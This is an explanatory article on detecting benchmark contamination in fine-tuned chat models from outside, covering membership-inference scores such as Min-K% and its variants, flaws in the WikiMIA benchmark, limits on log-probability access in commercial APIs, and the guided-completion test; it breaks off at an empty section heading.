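# Detecting benchmark contamination in fine-tuned chat models from the outside, and how fine-tuning confounds it

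## Benchmark contamination, the training of chat models, and what an outsider can observe

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, usually questions with known answers, that researchers use to score and compare language models. The comparison assumes that no model was trained on the items. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where most benchmarks are also available. When benchmark items or close copies end up in a model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated for that model. A high score may then reflect recall of the items as well as the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

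Developers could show whether a benchmark was in a model's training data by publishing that data, but few do. In October 2024, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues looked up the top ten models on a public leaderboard and found that none had a disclosed training corpus (*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*). An outsider therefore has to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member), which researchers call membership inference. They developed most of the methods on base models, which have only learned to predict the next piece of text. The public mostly uses chat models, which developers make by training a base model further to answer users, and that further training changes the behaviour that the tests measure.

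### Kinds of exposure

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as any leakage of the evaluation data into the training data. It distinguishes leakage of the question alone from leakage of the question with its answer. A web page that reprints exam questions without the key leaks only the questions, while a code repository that hosts the benchmark's data file leaks the answers too. Answers can also leak without their questions, for instance in a bare answer key, but a model can learn little from a list of letters without the questions they answer.

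Paraphrases are harder to classify. Fu and colleagues handle them with a function b(x, x′) that equals 1 when two texts count as the same item and 0 otherwise. A model M is contaminated by an item x if its training data contain at least one text x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1. The auditor chooses b, so a reworded question in the training data counts as contamination only if the chosen b treats the same problem in different words as the same item. Even for plain copies, b must allow some differences, because developers deduplicate, filter and mask their data, so the version in the training set often differs slightly from the published one.

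Most developers who check their own data look for shared strings. According to a survey by Ravaut and colleagues, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 shared words for GPT-3 and shared 50-character strings for GPT-4, and in both cases concluded that contamination had little effect on scores. These findings offer weak reassurance because string matching misses rewording and does badly on code, where two functions can share their logic but hardly any text. The survey also describes an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues pretrained the small model GPT-2 from scratch on its ordinary corpus, on that corpus plus the input texts of four evaluation datasets, and on the corpus plus those texts with their labels. Contamination clearly raised performance, and the string-matching rule that Meta had used for Llama 2 did not identify the contaminated items effectively. Meta's later check, for Llama 3, did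 find that contamination affected scores on two common-sense benchmarks, PiQA and HellaSwag.

Many benchmarks come with an official training split, a separate set of items released for models to learn from. Using it is allowed and is not contamination unless the two splits overlap, which Ravaut and colleagues note can happen in very large datasets. It still makes contamination harder to detect, because the training items usually share their source, format and style with the test items. A model trained on them will tend to predict the test items more easily, even if none have leaked. Zhao and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, tried to separate the two cases by dividing a model's score by its consistency, meaning how often it reaches the same output along different reasoning paths. They read a clearly higher ratio on the training split as ordinary fine-tuning and a higher ratio on the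 test split as a sign of contamination. The rule is sensible if a developer used only one of the splits. If the developer used both, the two ratios could rise together, and comparing them would not reveal the contamination.

Fu and colleagues call a dataset fully contaminated when every item in it has leaked and partially contaminated when at least one has. By that definition, a single leaked item among ten thousand makes a benchmark partially contaminated, although its effect on the score would be too small to notice. An audit that reports contamination without estimating its extent therefore provides very little information.

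### Where benchmark items enter the training of a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, using web pages, books, code and other text. The model is trained to predict every token in a document, so a page containing a benchmark question and its answer trains it on the wording of both. The amount of leakage varies widely between benchmarks, as the counts collected by Ravaut and colleagues show. Dodge and colleagues found from under 2% to over 50% of various datasets in C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. Li's comparison of benchmarks with web pages gave 1% for Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 47% for C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark.

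The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with good responses. Developers often build these examples by reformatting existing datasets, including official training splits, and a careless script can include the test split too. They also use other models to write examples, and a model that has memorized a benchmark may reproduce its questions in slightly different words. Developers commonly train the model to predict only the response, with the prompt as context. Training on a leaked benchmark item then raises the probability of the answer given the question, but has much less direct effect on the probability of the question's own wording.

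In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones, either through reinforcement learning or a direct method such as DPO (direct preference optimization). Benchmark questions can end up among the prompts, for example when users paste them into a chat service whose logs the developer reuses. A model usually writes the responses, so the training data may not contain the official answer in its published wording.

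Reasoning models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model produces several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks each one against the known answer or a set of unit tests, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem. If the problem is a benchmark item, the model may practice on it many times. But this stage doesn't train the model to predict the text of the question or the answer key, and the key affects training only through the result of the check. This kind of leak can therefore raise a score considerably while leaving little trace that a test for memorized wording could detect.

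### The probability of a text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Because such products become tiny, researchers add up logarithms instead, and the sum is the text's log-likelihood. Perplexity converts this into a figure that does not grow with length. For a text of N tokens it is

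perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)),

and lower values mean a more predictable text.

Suppose a word problem begins "Maria baked" and continues with the four tokens "48", "muffins", "today" and a full stop, and a model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, the log-likelihood is −4.61, and the perplexity is about 3.2. If a second model gives "48" a probability of 0.9 and the other tokens the same probabilities as the first, the product rises to 0.09 and the perplexity falls to about 1.8. Nothing in the story makes 48 more likely than 36, so a high probability on that token is better evidence of memorization than a high probability on the full stop. Min-K%, a score that averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in a text, is based on much the same intuition.

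Developers train chat models on conversations wrapped in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's text begins and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. The probability a chat model assigns to a benchmark question therefore depends on where the auditor places it. The auditor may submit the question bare, as it would have appeared on a web page, or inside the user's turn, where the model has had little training in predicting anything, or inside the assistant's turn, where the question is one of many things an assistant might plausibly write. Audits that place the text differently measure different quantities, even on the same model.

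### What the auditor can see

Papers use the same names for different levels of access. Ravaut and colleagues call access to token probabilities "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for cases where only generated text is visible. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, count perplexity and Min-K% as "black-box" methods and use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows part of the training data. The terms "text-only access" and "token-probability access" are clearer, and it helps to check which one a paper means before relying on its results.

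An auditor with access to token probabilities can score a chosen text by perplexity or Min-K%, or compare the model's score with its score on an altered copy or with a second model's score on the same text. An auditor with text-only access can ask for a missing part of an item, as in guided completion, where the prompt names the dataset and requests the exact remainder. The auditor can also mask a name or number and check whether the model restores it, measure how much repeated answers vary, or compare scores on old and new questions.

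The level of access an outsider gets depends on the provider, and in 2026 the large ones have offered less than many detection papers assume. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its chat interface, lists an option that returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates, but none that does so for the tokens in the prompt. *Using GPT-6*, the company's guide to its current models, tells developers to remove the log-probability option whenever the model's reasoning is switched on. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so the option is usable only on models such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna.

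Google expanded and then reduced access to log-probabilities within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on the company's cloud platform in July 2025. By the end of April 2026, users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were reporting that their requests had begun to fail. A developer later asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread started by J_Kvt, and was told that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than an official notice, and Google's reference page, *Generate content with the Gemini API*, still lists the option without naming the models that support it. The documented option returns log-probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates and up to 20 alternatives at each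 step.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through OpenAI's software library, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns the field empty. For xAI's Grok models, the documentation for Pydantic's third-party client library lists an option to return log-probabilities for output tokens, but the newest Grok models may not support it.

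Probabilities for output tokens are a poor substitute for probabilities of the prompt. An auditor could try to reconstruct a benchmark item's score by submitting its opening, requesting one token, looking for the true next token among the listed alternatives, and repeating this to the end. But the interface lists no value for tokens outside the top 20, and Min-K% uses those improbable tokens. The chat template adds another problem, because the interface takes messages labelled by role and the model normally starts a new reply instead of continuing the message. The auditor therefore learns how likely the item's next token is as the start of a reply.

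These limits do not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The forum thread *Add scores output from TGI* describes the two settings that make Hugging Face's text-generation server return log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the output. The auditor can also leave out the chat template. In practice, the tests that score a chosen text therefore apply in full mainly to open-weight models, and an outsider has to work largely with generated text for the leading closed models.

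Text-only tests have also become harder to run. Many of them assume greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. Auditors normally request this by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but OpenAI tells developers to remove that parameter when reasoning is on, and Anthropic's compatibility route returns an error for any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. The auditor then has to sample many times and count how often the exact text appears. Google's interface can also halt a response that its filter has flagged as an unauthorized citation. In a completion test, the halted response looks like a failure to recite, even though the filter may have halted it because the model was reciting.

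### Measuring how well a detector works

Researchers test a detector on texts whose membership they know. They usually summarize its performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A second measure, the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 5% false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of members the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of non-members.

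Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch very different shares of members at 5% FPR. One detector might give a fifth of the members higher scores than any non-member and be unable to tell the remaining members from non-members. Its AUROC is 0.6, and it catches 24% of members at 5% FPR. Another might give a fifth of the non-members lower scores than any member and be unable to separate the rest. Its AUROC is also 0.6, but it catches only about 6% of members at 5% FPR, so it can help rule out contamination for some texts but is nearly useless for showing that a text was in the training data.

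An accusation against one developer depends on the few highest scores, where the AUROC is uninformative because it averages over every possible threshold. Even with the better detector, about two flags in three would be wrong if 100 of 1,000 texts were members, because it would flag 24 members and 45 non-members. Its 5% false-positive rate holds only if the auditor set the threshold on a reference set, a collection of known non-members that otherwise resemble the suspect texts.

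### Why the base model and the chat model need separate answers

Researchers often compare a base model with its chat version to learn what fine-tuning did. If the base model scores 45% on a mathematics benchmark and the chat model 60%, the gain looks like better reasoning, but it may be mostly recall if the SFT examples included the test items. The items may also have leaked during pretraining, with the base model unable to use what it had memorized until fine-tuning taught it to answer in the expected format.

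The opposite error is also possible. A base model that completes leaked items from memory has an inflated score, and fine-tuning that disrupts this recitation will lower it. The model then appears to have lost a capability that it may never have had. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to know at which stage the items entered the training data, and testing only the chat model seldom reveals this.

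## Detection from token probabilities: Min-K% and related scores

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to make the texts in its training data more probable. A text in that data (a member) should therefore end up somewhat more probable than a similar text outside it (a non-member). An auditor with access to token probabilities can check whether a benchmark item has a suspiciously high probability. Researchers have refined this test many times, mostly because a text can be probable for reasons other than having been in the training data.

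### The loss test and its early corrections

Pretraining minimizes loss, which is the logarithm of a text's perplexity. In the loss test, the auditor flags a text as a member of the training data if its loss is below a threshold. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, trace the test to a 2018 paper by Yeom and colleagues.

Easy text also has a low loss, whether or not it was in the training data. Fu and colleagues measured this effect on Pythia-6.9B, one of the open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a separate test split. Over the first 200 tokens of each text, scientific papers from arXiv had an average perplexity of 7.9 for members (texts in the training data) and 8.0 for non-members. For YouTube subtitles the averages were 13.2 and 12.7, so the members were slightly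 harder to predict. A perplexity threshold of 10 would separate papers from subtitles fairly well but would be almost useless for detecting membership. When Fu and colleagues took members from one kind of source and non-members from another, the AUROC was high if the members came from the easier source and low if they came from the harder one.

An auditor can try to correct for difficulty by dividing the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text has a low loss but also a small compressed size, so the division offsets some of the effect of repetition on the score. The correction takes little compute, but it is crude because compression shortens repeated strings and doesn't account for sentences that are predictable because they state well-known facts.

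A second language model gives a better estimate of difficulty. The reference-model score is

score = loss under the tested model − loss under the reference model,

and a strongly negative value suggests membership. Suppose the tested model has a loss of 1.2 on one question and 2.0 on another, while the reference model has losses of 1.3 and 2.8. The loss test would pick out the first question as the likelier member. The reference-model scores are −0.1 and −0.8, which point to the second question, because the tested model finds it much easier than another model does.

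The method depends on a suitable reference model, ideally one trained on the same kind of text as the tested model but on none of the same documents. Duan and colleagues tried a range of reference models and found that most worked poorly, as did a combination of all of them. Because developers crawl the same web, a benchmark that leaked into one model's training data may well have leaked into the other's, and the subtraction then cancels the evidence. Using the chat model's own base model as the reference has other problems.

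The neighborhood score doesn't need a second model. The auditor makes slightly altered copies of the text, for example by swapping words for synonyms, and subtracts their average loss from the loss of the original. But as Fu and colleagues point out, the original can have a lower loss merely because the substitutes are rarer words.

### Min-K%

Min-K% comes from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They reasoned that most tokens in any text are easy to predict, so their probabilities say little about membership. An unseen text is likely to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, and a text from the training data should contain fewer of them. The auditor computes the log-probability of every token given the ones before it, keeps the K% of tokens with the lowest values, and averages those:

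Min-K%(text) = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens),

where the sum runs over the selected tokens and E is how many there are. A higher score, closer to zero, suggests membership. Shi and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 50 on a separate validation set and settled on 20.

Suppose a model gives the ten tokens of a short text log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.3, −0.2, −4.0, −0.5, −0.1, −6.0, −0.4, −0.2 and −1.2. With K = 20%, the auditor averages the two lowest values, −6.0 and −4.0, and gets −5.0. The mean over all ten tokens is −1.3.

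If the same text had appeared in the training data often enough for the model to learn its two surprising tokens, their log-probabilities might rise from −4.0 to −1.5 (about 2% to 22%) and from −6.0 to −2.0 (about 0.2% to 14%). Min-K% would then rise from −5.0 to −1.75, but the plain mean would rise only from −1.3 to −0.65, because it also averages over the other eight tokens, which already had high probabilities and could improve little.

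Min-K% also varies more from one non-member to the next, so a larger movement does not necessarily make it a better test. An unseen text whose two least probable tokens have log-probabilities of −1.8 and −1.6 gets a score of −1.7, higher than the memorized text in the example. Min-K% focuses on the tokens where memorization ought to show, but it does not estimate how hard those tokens would be to predict without memorization.

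### Min-K%++, Gap-K% and ReCaLL

Min-K%++, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Min-K%++*, adds such an estimate at each position. It compares the actual token with the alternatives that the model considered likely:

z = (log p(token | preceding tokens) − μ) / σ.

Here μ is the expected log-probability of a next token drawn from the model's own distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of that log-probability. The auditor then averages the lowest K% of the z values, as in Min-K%.

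Suppose the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.2 at two positions. At the first, eight alternatives have a probability of 0.1 each, so the actual token is the model's top choice, and z is +2. At the second, a single alternative has the remaining 0.8, and z is −2. Min-K% uses the same log probability, −1.6, for both positions, while Min-K%++ treats the first as a sign of membership and the second as a sign against it.

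Zhang and colleagues derived the score from the more general claim that training texts tend to lie at or near local maxima of a model's learned probability. If so, changing any one part of a training text should usually make it less probable. Their argument starts with models of continuous quantities, where maximum-likelihood training (the kind used in pretraining) also tends to flatten the slope of the log-probability at the training points and make its curvature negative there. They tested this on an image generator by altering single pixels of its training images and found that the original pixel values were local maxima.

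The image test supports a claim about text only indirectly. Tokens are discrete, so slope and curvature have no exact counterpart, and Zhang and colleagues instead check whether the actual token is at or near the top of the model's list of likely next tokens. The test also used training images, so it leaves open whether unseen images would lie at similar peaks. Unseen text clearly can, since "Paris" will be the top choice after "The capital of France is" even in sentences that no one had written before the model was trained.

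In *Gap-K%* (January 2026), Kwak and Kim compare the actual token with the model's top choice. They subtract the top choice's log-probability from the actual token's and divide by the same σ. In the example above, the result is 0 at the first position and −2.5 at the second. They reason that pretraining pushes down hardest on whichever wrong token has the highest probability, so confident errors should be rarer on training texts. They also average each value with its neighbors before selecting the lowest K%, because memorized passages usually span several tokens.

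In *ReCaLL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) measure a text's log-likelihood alone and then after a prefix of known non-members, and divide the second figure by the first. They found that an unfamiliar prefix lowers the log-likelihood of members more than that of non-members. Log-likelihoods are negative, so a larger drop gives a higher ratio. A member that goes from −100 to −115 scores 1.15, and a non-member that goes from −130 to −132 scores about 1.02. They explain that the prefix disturbs predictions that rest on memorization, and few predictions on unseen text do.

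### The WikiMIA results

To test Min-K%, Shi and colleagues needed texts that they knew were or were not in a model's training data, which developers had often not published. They built a benchmark called WikiMIA, which uses dates to label texts as members or non-members of the training data. The non-members are 394 Wikipedia pages about events from after January 1, 2023, and the members are 394 event pages from before 2017. For a model trained between those dates, the training data could not have included the recent pages and almost certainly included the old ones if the developer had used Wikipedia. The researchers also had ChatGPT paraphrase the pages to test whether the scores still worked on reworded text.

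Averaged across five models and over both original and paraphrased pages, Min-K% reached an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.67 for the loss test. Detection improved with larger models and longer texts, which fits the idea that both allow more memorization. Later scores did better. Zhang and colleagues reported gains of 6 to 10 points over Min-K% with Min-K%++, Xie and colleagues reached about 0.90 with ReCaLL, and Gap-K% beat Min-K%++ by 2.4 points.

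Paraphrasing the pages barely affected Min-K%. On LLaMA-65B, the AUROC was 0.74 for both the original and reworded versions. If the score had been detecting memorized wording, paraphrasing should have weakened it noticeably.

Shi and colleagues also applied Min-K% to books, using a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Min-K% distinguished excerpts of 50 books the model was known to have memorized from excerpts of 50 books first published in 2023, with an AUROC of 0.88. They used these excerpts to choose a threshold, then applied it to 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that is part of the Pile. Min-K% flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data in nearly 90 of those books.

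### Why WikiMIA overstates performance

WikiMIA's members and non-members differ in date as well as membership. A page about an event in 2023 mentions 2023, along with people and topics that were less prominent before 2017. A model trained between those dates will predict such a page less accurately than an old one, even if neither was in its training data.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much of the reported performance could come from differences between member and non-member texts. They built "blind" classifiers that guess membership from the text alone, without querying a language model. These should do no better than chance if members and non-members come from the same distribution. At a 5% false-positive rate on WikiMIA, a rule that only looked for dates in the text caught 52.3% of members and a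 classifier that used word counts caught 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for Min-K%++, the best published score.

Das and colleagues found the same flaw in all eight evaluation datasets they examined. On the GPT-3 book excerpts, their word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.91, higher than that of Min-K%. This matters for the Books3 finding because all the non-members used to set the threshold were books from 2023, so the experiment doesn't show how often the threshold would flag an older book that OpenAI had never used. OpenAI may well have trained on most of the Books3 books tested, but the share of flagged excerpts cannot establish that.

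Matching the texts more carefully can still leave differences between members and non-members. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) re-examined a dataset of Project Gutenberg books from their earlier work, in which they had matched members and non-members by original publication year. A blind classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. Removing the first and last tenth of every book only lowered the AUROC to 0.89. The books that went online later also contained less old formatting and fewer racial slurs.

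Even texts written one month apart can differ detectably. Das and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month. Their blind classifier, which had no access to a model, caught 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best score that used a model.

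Duan and colleagues kept the model and the score fixed and changed only the non-members. On Pythia-12B, Min-K% had an AUROC of 0.517 when members and non-members were Wikipedia texts from the Pile's own training and test splits. When they replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 or later, the AUROC rose to 0.719, close to the figure Shi and colleagues had reported. The reference-model score's AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they do not claim that dates explain all of the original results.

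The date problem may also explain ReCaLL's unusually high scores. Xie and colleagues took their prefixes from the test set's own non-members, which in WikiMIA are all pages about recent events. A prefix about one event from 2023 probably makes another page from 2023 easier to predict, and helps less with a page from 2015. The ratio would then separate new pages from old ones even if the model had memorized none of them.

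A benchmark audit can easily repeat this mistake. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model was trained on a mathematics benchmark from 2021 and writes new problems in 2026 as the reference set. If the old problems get higher scores, the cause may be contamination, but it may also be that the new problems mention newer products or are written in a different style, or that the old ones resemble the many textbook exercises on the web. Running a blind classifier on the two sets is a quick check. If it can tell them apart, a difference in Min-K% is hard to interpret.

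### Results on matched texts

A fair test needs members and non-members from the same distribution. Duan and colleagues took both from the Pile, removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, and released the result as the MIMIR benchmark. They ran five scores on models with up to 12 billion parameters. No score reached an AUROC of 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code, where several came close to 0.7.

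The GitHub exception is weaker than it looks. Code is so repetitive that 77% of the seven-word sequences in the average GitHub non-member also occur in the Pile's training data. Removing the non-members with the most overlap therefore leaves unusual files. Meeus and colleagues found that a blind classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.68 on the GitHub part of MIMIR, about as good as the scores computed with access to a model.

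*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison more cleanly. Developers shuffle the training data before pretraining, so the texts used before and after a given step come from the same distribution. Some developers publish the order of the data and checkpoints from different points in training. Wang and colleagues took the Pythia models at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. They sampled members from the steps before that point and non-members from the 1,500 steps after it. Four types of blind classifier performed close to chance at telling the two sets apart, with AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505.

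On these sets, six published scores had AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513 for Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard error was about 0.013, so none differed meaningfully from chance. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 7B, an open model trained on a different corpus, and got AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.521. The table compares these figures with those Xie and colleagues obtained using the same scores on Pythia-6.9B, both for 32-token WikiMIA texts and averaged over MIMIR's seven kinds of text.

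| Score | WikiMIA, Pythia-6.9B | MIMIR, Pythia-6.9B | CheckMIABench, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.636 | 0.544 | 0.505 |
| zlib | 0.641 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Min-K% | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.703 | 0.570 | 0.490 |
| ReCaLL | 0.916 | 0.558 | 0.521 |

Kwak and Kim report that Gap-K% has the best average on MIMIR for most model sizes, but those averages include GitHub, which raises them. On Pythia-12B, the AUROC of Gap-K% was only 0.586 for Wikipedia and 0.520 for general web text. Wang and colleagues did not test Gap-K%.

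These results also challenge the argument behind Min-K%++. If members were more likely than comparable non-members to lie near local maxima, Min-K%++ should separate them on a clean split. Its AUROC on the Pythia models was between 0.489 and 0.499, slightly below chance at every size. Training texts may still lie near local maxima, but unseen texts of the same kind seem to do so about as often, which is a problem for an auditor trying to tell them apart.

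The scores did no better at low false-positive rates, which matter most for an accusation. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected between 0.6% and 2.5% of members on Pythia. The 2.5% came from MoPe, a score that requires altering the model's weights, on the smallest model. On the largest model, MoPe detected 0.6%.

Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for such weak results. Developers typically train on each document about once, among billions of others, which may leave hardly any trace of it. Non-members also share so many phrases with members that the distinction between them is unclear. In support of the first reason, they found that the AUROC rose steadily with more training passes over the same data.

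That finding limits how far the negative results apply to benchmarks. Wang and colleagues sampled ordinary documents from a deduplicated corpus, whereas dozens of web pages may contain copies of a popular benchmark question that deduplication misses. Shi and colleagues also found detection easier when a test example occurred more often in the training data. The scores may therefore work on heavily repeated items, although an outsider rarely knows how often an item was repeated.

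Edited copies are harder to detect. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in member texts with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that flags 5% of real non-members, the loss test flagged only 0.8% of the edited arXiv texts and 0.5% of the edited Wikipedia texts. The edited copies thus looked less like training data than texts the developer had never used, presumably because the substituted words fit less naturally. This casts further doubt on the robustness to paraphrase that Min-K% had seemed to show on WikiMIA.

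### Pooling many texts

A signal too weak to detect in one text may be detectable across many. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, trained a simple model to combine ten measurements, including perplexity and Min-K%, into one score for each passage. They tested whether a collection's average score differed from the average for known non-members. On Pythia-6.9B, AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.51 for single sentences. For collections of 500 documents, they were 0.94 on arXiv papers, 0.84 on Wikipedia and 0.71 on Hacker News posts, where results varied widely between runs.

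Benchmarks are harder to detect this way because they are short. The average document in these tests had about 14,000 tokens, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each amounts to roughly seven documents. Puerto and colleagues found performance barely above chance for collections of a few dozen documents. Their method also needed 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members to learn how to combine the measurements. If a model's training mixture is unpublished, an auditor may be able to write non-members but has few ways to confirm members.

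Pooling also makes small mismatches between the suspect texts and the reference set easier to detect. If benchmark questions are slightly easier than the reference questions, the difference is too small to detect from one question but becomes statistically significant over a thousand. A small p-value then shows that the two sets differ, which a blind classifier could have shown without the model's scores.

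### Assumptions that carry over to chat models

All of these scores treat the tested text as a document. The auditor normally gives the model the bare text and records each token's probability from the beginning. Even for base models, this only approximates the training conditions, because developers pack documents together during pretraining. Meeus and colleagues note that the model therefore learns a passage with other text in front of it. The mismatch is larger for chat models, because items seen during SFT appeared inside a chat template.

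The scores also assume that training raised the probability of every token in the text. This is true of pretraining, but SFT often trains only the response. Fu and colleagues saw signs of this in a model fine-tuned on medical tasks. On one of its datasets, perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.63 over the first 50 tokens and 0.99 over the first 200. They attribute the difference to the opening tokens, which served as the prompt and were not a direct target of training. On another dataset from the same model, the 200-token figure was only 0.59, so an auditor can't expect 0.99 from SFT data in general.

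Finally, the scores treat a token's probability as an estimate of how often that token followed similar contexts in the training texts. Pretraining teaches a model to make such estimates, but SFT and RLHF train it to give good responses, which can raise or lower the probability of a benchmark question even when its membership in the training data hasn't changed. If an auditor calibrates a Min-K% threshold on a base model, its false-positive rate on the chat version is therefore unknown. Meeus and colleagues excluded models trained with reinforcement learning from their analysis, and the fair tests by Duan, Wang and their colleagues all used base models.

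Some of the newer scores also need more access to the model than Min-K% does. Min-K% needs only the probabilities of the text's own tokens, but μ and σ in Min-K%++ depend on the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, and Gap-K% uses the same σ.

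## Detection from generated text: guided completion and related tests

If a chat model returns only text, an auditor cannot compute Min-K% and related scores but can still check the model's output for memorized wording. The most direct way is to give the model the beginning of a benchmark item and see whether it produces the rest.

### Guided completion

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, introduced guided completion and used it to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven datasets. They drew ten random items from each split of each dataset and cut each item in two. For sentence pairs, they showed the model the first sentence and hid the second.

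The guided completion test used two prompts, both at temperature zero. The guided prompt names the dataset and split, gives the opening of an item and its label if it has one, and asks for the rest exactly as it appears in the dataset. The general prompt gives the same opening but does not name the dataset or split, and asks only for a suitable continuation.

Suppose the test split of an invented benchmark, FarmMath, contains this item: "Tomas keeps bees and filled 37 jars with honey. On Saturday he sold 14 jars at the market and gave 5 to his neighbor Ilse. How many jars are left?" The auditor cuts it after "On Saturday". Given the general prompt, the model writes "he sold 12 jars to a shop. How many jars are left?" Given the guided prompt, it reproduces the rest of the original item word for word.

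The auditor can compare the outputs with the true remainder using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The general output has 12 words, the true remainder has 19, and their longest shared sequence has nine, so the score in its common form is 2 × 9 / (12 + 19) = 0.58. The guided output scores 1. Golchin and Surdeanu also used BLEURT, a trained model that estimates how close two texts are in meaning.

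A score of 0.58 is high for two different word problems, mostly because they share stock phrases. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore also used GPT-4 as a judge. They showed it a few completions that people had labelled as exact or near-exact matches, then asked it to classify the rest. In the FarmMath example, such a judge should accept the guided output as an exact match and reject the general one, which has the wrong numbers and events.

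They tried two rules for deciding from these results whether the whole split was contaminated. Under the overlap rule, a split counts as contaminated if the guided prompt produces a significantly higher average overlap than the general prompt. Under the judge rule, it counts as contaminated if GPT-4 finds at least one exact match or two near-exact matches among the ten guided completions.

Naming the dataset in the prompt may raise the overlap score even without contamination, because the name also indicates what kind of text to write. The overlap rule excludes this possibility. If a model's training data included descriptions of XSum, a collection of single-sentence news summaries, naming XSum may lead the model to write a single sentence, which is closer in form to the original. On XSum's training split, naming the dataset raised GPT-4's average ROUGE-L from 0.18 to 0.38, yet human readers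 did not find enough matches to call the split contaminated.

The judge rule avoids some of this, but an exact match is weak evidence of contamination if the missing text is easy to work out. In an example from WNLI, a dataset about pronouns, the prompt contained a sentence about a cat that ran up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top". GPT-4 correctly completed the item with "The cat waited at the top." A model that had learned the dataset's format could have produced that sentence without being trained on the item.

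### What the reported accuracy measures

The judge rule gave the right verdict on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5, which Golchin and Surdeanu report as 92% to 100% accuracy. The overlap rule was less reliable. With ROUGE-L it was right on 13 splits for GPT-4 but only 7 for GPT-3.5, and with BLEURT on 11 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-3.5.

Two human experts set the "right" verdicts by reading the completions and applying the same rule of one exact or two near-exact matches. The accuracy therefore measures how well GPT-4 agrees with people about whether two texts match, not how often the verdicts were true of the training data, which Golchin and Surdeanu could not inspect. If OpenAI had trained on a split but the model failed to reproduce it, both GPT-4 and the experts would have called the split uncontaminated, and their agreement would have counted as a success.

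The figure for GPT-3.5 is even weaker evidence. The experts flagged only one of its 14 splits, the XSum test split, and the judge missed it. A rule that always returned "not contaminated" would also have been right 13 times out of 14.

Golchin and Surdeanu also checked the method on a model they had contaminated on purpose. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on part of each of three training splits that the experts had found clean for that model. Guided completion then produced at least one exact match for every dataset. For one item, the original model wrote a long paraphrase of the opening, while the contaminated model wrote the reference sentence, "Jupiter has twelve moons."

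This is better evidence than the agreement with human readers, because the training data were known. But the case also favors the method, because the training examples included the names of the dataset and the split, so the guided prompt repeated cues that had recently appeared beside the items in training. A web page that reprints a benchmark question may not mention either name, and the model may have been trained on that page long before the developer fine-tuned it for chat.

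### The Data Contamination Quiz

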